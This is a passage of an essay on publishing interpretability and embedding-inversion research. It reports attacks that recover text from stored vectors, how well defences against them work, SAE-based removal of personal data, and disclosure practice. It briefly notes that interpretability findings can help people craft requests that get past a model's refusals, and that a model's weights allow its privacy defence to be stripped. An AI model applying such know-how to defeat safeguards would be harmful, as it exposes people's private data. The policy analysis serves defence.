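Secrecy would also leave operators believing that their vectors are anonymous. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) justifies publishing an attack as a way to show that embeddings need the same protection as the documents they came from. Researchers could issue that warning without describing the attack, but operators need details to choose a defence.

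Some document search systems index each page by storing a vector for each small patch, row by row. Researchers trained a model to redraw pages from these vectors and recovered 47.4% of the words on average. To test whether the redrawn pages identified their sources, they searched for each one among 19,252 pages. The original came first 98.4% of the time.

An operator might try to prevent this by shuffling each page's vectors, which leaves search results unchanged. Shuffling reduced the figure from 98.4% to 3.8%, but it rose to 93.5% when the researchers trained a second model to put the vectors back in order. On another encoder, reordering raised it only to 11.2%. Merging similar vectors to leave about a third as many reduced the figure to 1.1% and preserved 99.2% of search quality. The researchers did not try to recover the positions of the merged vectors, so a stronger attack may exist.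 Even so, an operator who had read only a general warning could easily have chosen shuffling over merging.

Openness also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. One group explained the networks' method in 2023, another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both groups' explanations were incomplete. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* relied on SAEs that other researchers had released, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines.

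A hospital that trusts a faulty method for removing sensitive attributes from embeddings may expose its patients, and someone who trusts a mislabeled feature may wrongly accuse people of belonging to a group. A small, trusted circle could check some removal methods and feature labels privately, but it would include fewer people with a reason to doubt them.

### Using interpretability to protect personal data

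Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire ran the messages through Llama-3.1-8B, converted the activations into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and trained a classifier to mark the personal details. It trained the classifier on invented messages, which avoided using customers' real data.

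The classifier's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same language model to find the details. It cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as larger language models with similar accuracy, and Rakuten deployed it. An organisation could run a filter like this before embedding its texts, which would keep many names out of the vectors.

The SAE was not essential, however, because a smaller language model that Goodfire had trained for the task identified as many details exactly and did better when partial matches counted. In favor of the SAE, Goodfire argues that one set of features can serve many filters, so adding another filter requires few extra resources.

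Interpretability can also reduce what a language model reveals from its training data. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B on emails from the company Enron, then gave it 13,200 prompts asking for people's email addresses. The model answered 5.15% of them, or about 680, with the right address. The researchers then suppressed activity linked to email addresses, either in the features of an SAE or directly in the model's activations. The table gives the share of prompts that still revealed an address, and the model's average accuracy on three sets of general questions.

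| Defence | Leaks, with SAE | Accuracy, with SAE | Leaks, without SAE | Accuracy, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| Switch off the 2,000 most active units | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Steer with a probe on selected units | 0.00% | 58.2% | 0.03% | 58.1% |
| Steer with the difference between averages | 0.00% | 56.6% | 0.00% | 57.3% |

The SAE has a clear advantage only in the second row, and that comparison isn't equal, because 2,000 is a small fraction of the SAE's 65,536 features but most of the model's 2,304 activations in that layer. In the third row, the difference in leaks is about four prompts out of 13,200. In the last row, the model kept more of its accuracy without the SAE.

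The prompts followed four fixed patterns, so an attacker with better prompts might recover more. Someone with the model's weights could also remove the defence, or steer the model towards leaking, as Marchyok and colleagues did.

In both cases a simpler method matched the SAE or came close, much as ordinary probes do in attacks. The defensive case for publishing SAE research therefore has to rest on cheaper audits and the chance of finding leaks that nobody thought to test for, rather than on better accuracy.

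### What researchers have said

Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". For example, a paper explaining how a language model recognises and refuses dangerous requests might help people write requests that the model won't refuse. They advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes not to publish. Researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model should first work with its developer to fix it. But Barez and colleagues reject restrictions on the field as a whole, because openness allows outside scrutiny and replication.

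Their examples concern attacks on a model or its safeguards, not the privacy of stored vectors. A developer can retrain a model whose safeguards have failed, but a hospital can't change vectors that someone has already copied. Their advice to consider each publication separately still applies, but they assume a developer can repair the damage.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, report that some researchers recommend selective publication, which usually means showing riskier findings to a small, trusted group first and publishing safer ones widely. The main fear is that understanding AI systems better will help companies build more powerful ones before anyone can control them. Bereska and Gavves come closer to privacy when they discuss model editing, which could be used to remove private data or censor information.

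*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains arguments on both sides. One participant argues that people who could use a tool to rewrite a game-playing AI by hand would also learn from it how to build stronger AI. By the same reasoning, today's tools are safe to publish because they explain so little. Another participant quotes the view that software improves through thousands of small changes by its users, so secrecy would keep interpretability tools poor. This applies to tools for embeddings too, but wide use would improve them for attackers as well as auditors.

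*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, lists misuse of interpretability techniques as a risk. Its examples are weakening the neurons that encode a model's safety features, censoring information, and using knowledge of a model's workings to design attacks on it. None of these involves stored embeddings. The catalogue doesn't prescribe when to act on the risks it describes, so the entry isn't a call for restrictions. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen et al., 2024) also lists dual use as a risk of interpretability, and it lists privacy protection as a benefit.

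Researchers who develop SAEs often see little risk in their own work. Some conferences require authors to describe their safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both answer that this requirement doesn't apply to them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls its negative impact minimal because it releases an evaluation method and no new dataset or deployable model. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) considers privacy more directly. It acknowledges that its web texts may contain personal information, but says the researchers analysed only overall statistics and did not try to recover sensitive attributes.

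These answers seem reasonable for the papers concerned, and a handful of papers can't represent a field. But the conference form's examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so someone releasing an SAE for a popular face encoder could answer honestly without thinking about stolen templates. A better question would be whether the release makes it easier to read vectors that organisations already store.

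### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a well-established compromise between secrecy and openness. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and agrees on a deadline for publication, often 90 days. The vendor writes a patch, customers install it, and the finder then publishes the details. The deadline pressures slow vendors, and most careful customers are safe by the time the details are public.

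Coordinated disclosure works less well for embeddings because there is usually no single vendor to tell and no patch to write. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* makes this point about its own attack. The encoders work as designed, and the risk comes from the way many organisations store their output, so each operator has to fix its own store. An operator could re-embed everything with another encoder, but the new vectors would probably leak too, and stolen copies of the old ones would still be exposed. The general weakness has been public since 2020, so a disclosure deadline would protect only the details of a new attack.

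Coordinated disclosure suits some specific problems. If a database company's software lets customers export one another's vectors, the company can fix the flaw. If a small neural network can recover an attribute that a vendor's eraser was meant to remove, the vendor can warn its customers and withdraw the product. If a public collection of embeddings reveals patients' names, a researcher should ask the host to remove the collection before publishing the finding, even though copies already downloaded will remain.

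For a general attack, researchers can follow parts of the practice by notifying the encoder's provider and the main database companies, waiting a few weeks, and publishing a tested defence alongside the attack.

### What to release

"Publishing a method" can mean releasing anything from a formula to people's own vectors, and the risks differ greatly.

| Release | Added help to attackers | Value to defenders | Can the researcher undo it? |
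|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Small for most SAE methods, larger for a new kind of inversion | High | No |
| Code | Moderate, mainly by saving skilled work | High | Hardly, once people have copied it |
| An SAE for a widely used encoder | Small | Moderate | Only by stopping new downloads |
| A trained inversion model | Moderate | Small if the code is public | Only by stopping new downloads |
| Names for sensitive features | Small for visible traits, large for traits learned from private records | Moderate | No |
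| Real people's vectors | Large | Small if public data would do | No |

Researchers should normally publish their ideas and code, because operators need them to test their own vectors and other researchers need them to check the results. A short delay to warn operators would be sensible if an attack worked on many existing stores, revealed much more than earlier methods and had no known defence.

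Withholding a trained SAE would achieve little, because attackers can quickly train their own on a single graphics card. A public SAE saves auditors the same work and lets different teams compare results on the same features. It becomes less useful for attacking new stores as organisations change encoders, though it will always work on old vectors.

Some researchers already withhold their trained inversion models. Elaasar and Lopes release their training and evaluation code but not the models, and *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* promises the same. This hinders defenders little, since they can train a model themselves, but it doesn't stop a determined thief either. At a hypothetical rental price of $1 an hour for each graphics card, training the models that attack OpenAI's encoder would cost about $300, plus the cost of embedding the training texts. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding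 Inversion* makes withholding models even less effective, because its attack doesn't need a separate inversion model for each encoder.

Names for sensitive features need more care. Withholding which feature detects a headscarf or baldness would protect hardly anyone, because anyone with software like Todorov and colleagues' could find such a feature. But if a hospital has used its own records to find a feature for a rare illness or a treatment, publishing that feature's number alongside the SAE would give attackers information they couldn't get from public data. The hospital should share it only with organisations that need to audit or erase the same attribute.

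Researchers should not publish real people's vectors to demonstrate an attack. Anyone who downloads the vectors can try every future method on them without having to steal them, and the researcher may be disclosing personal data unlawfully. Public photographs, published texts and invented records are enough for most demonstrations. If a demonstration requires patient data, the researcher can publish the code and let others send their tests to the hospital that holds the data, which can run them.
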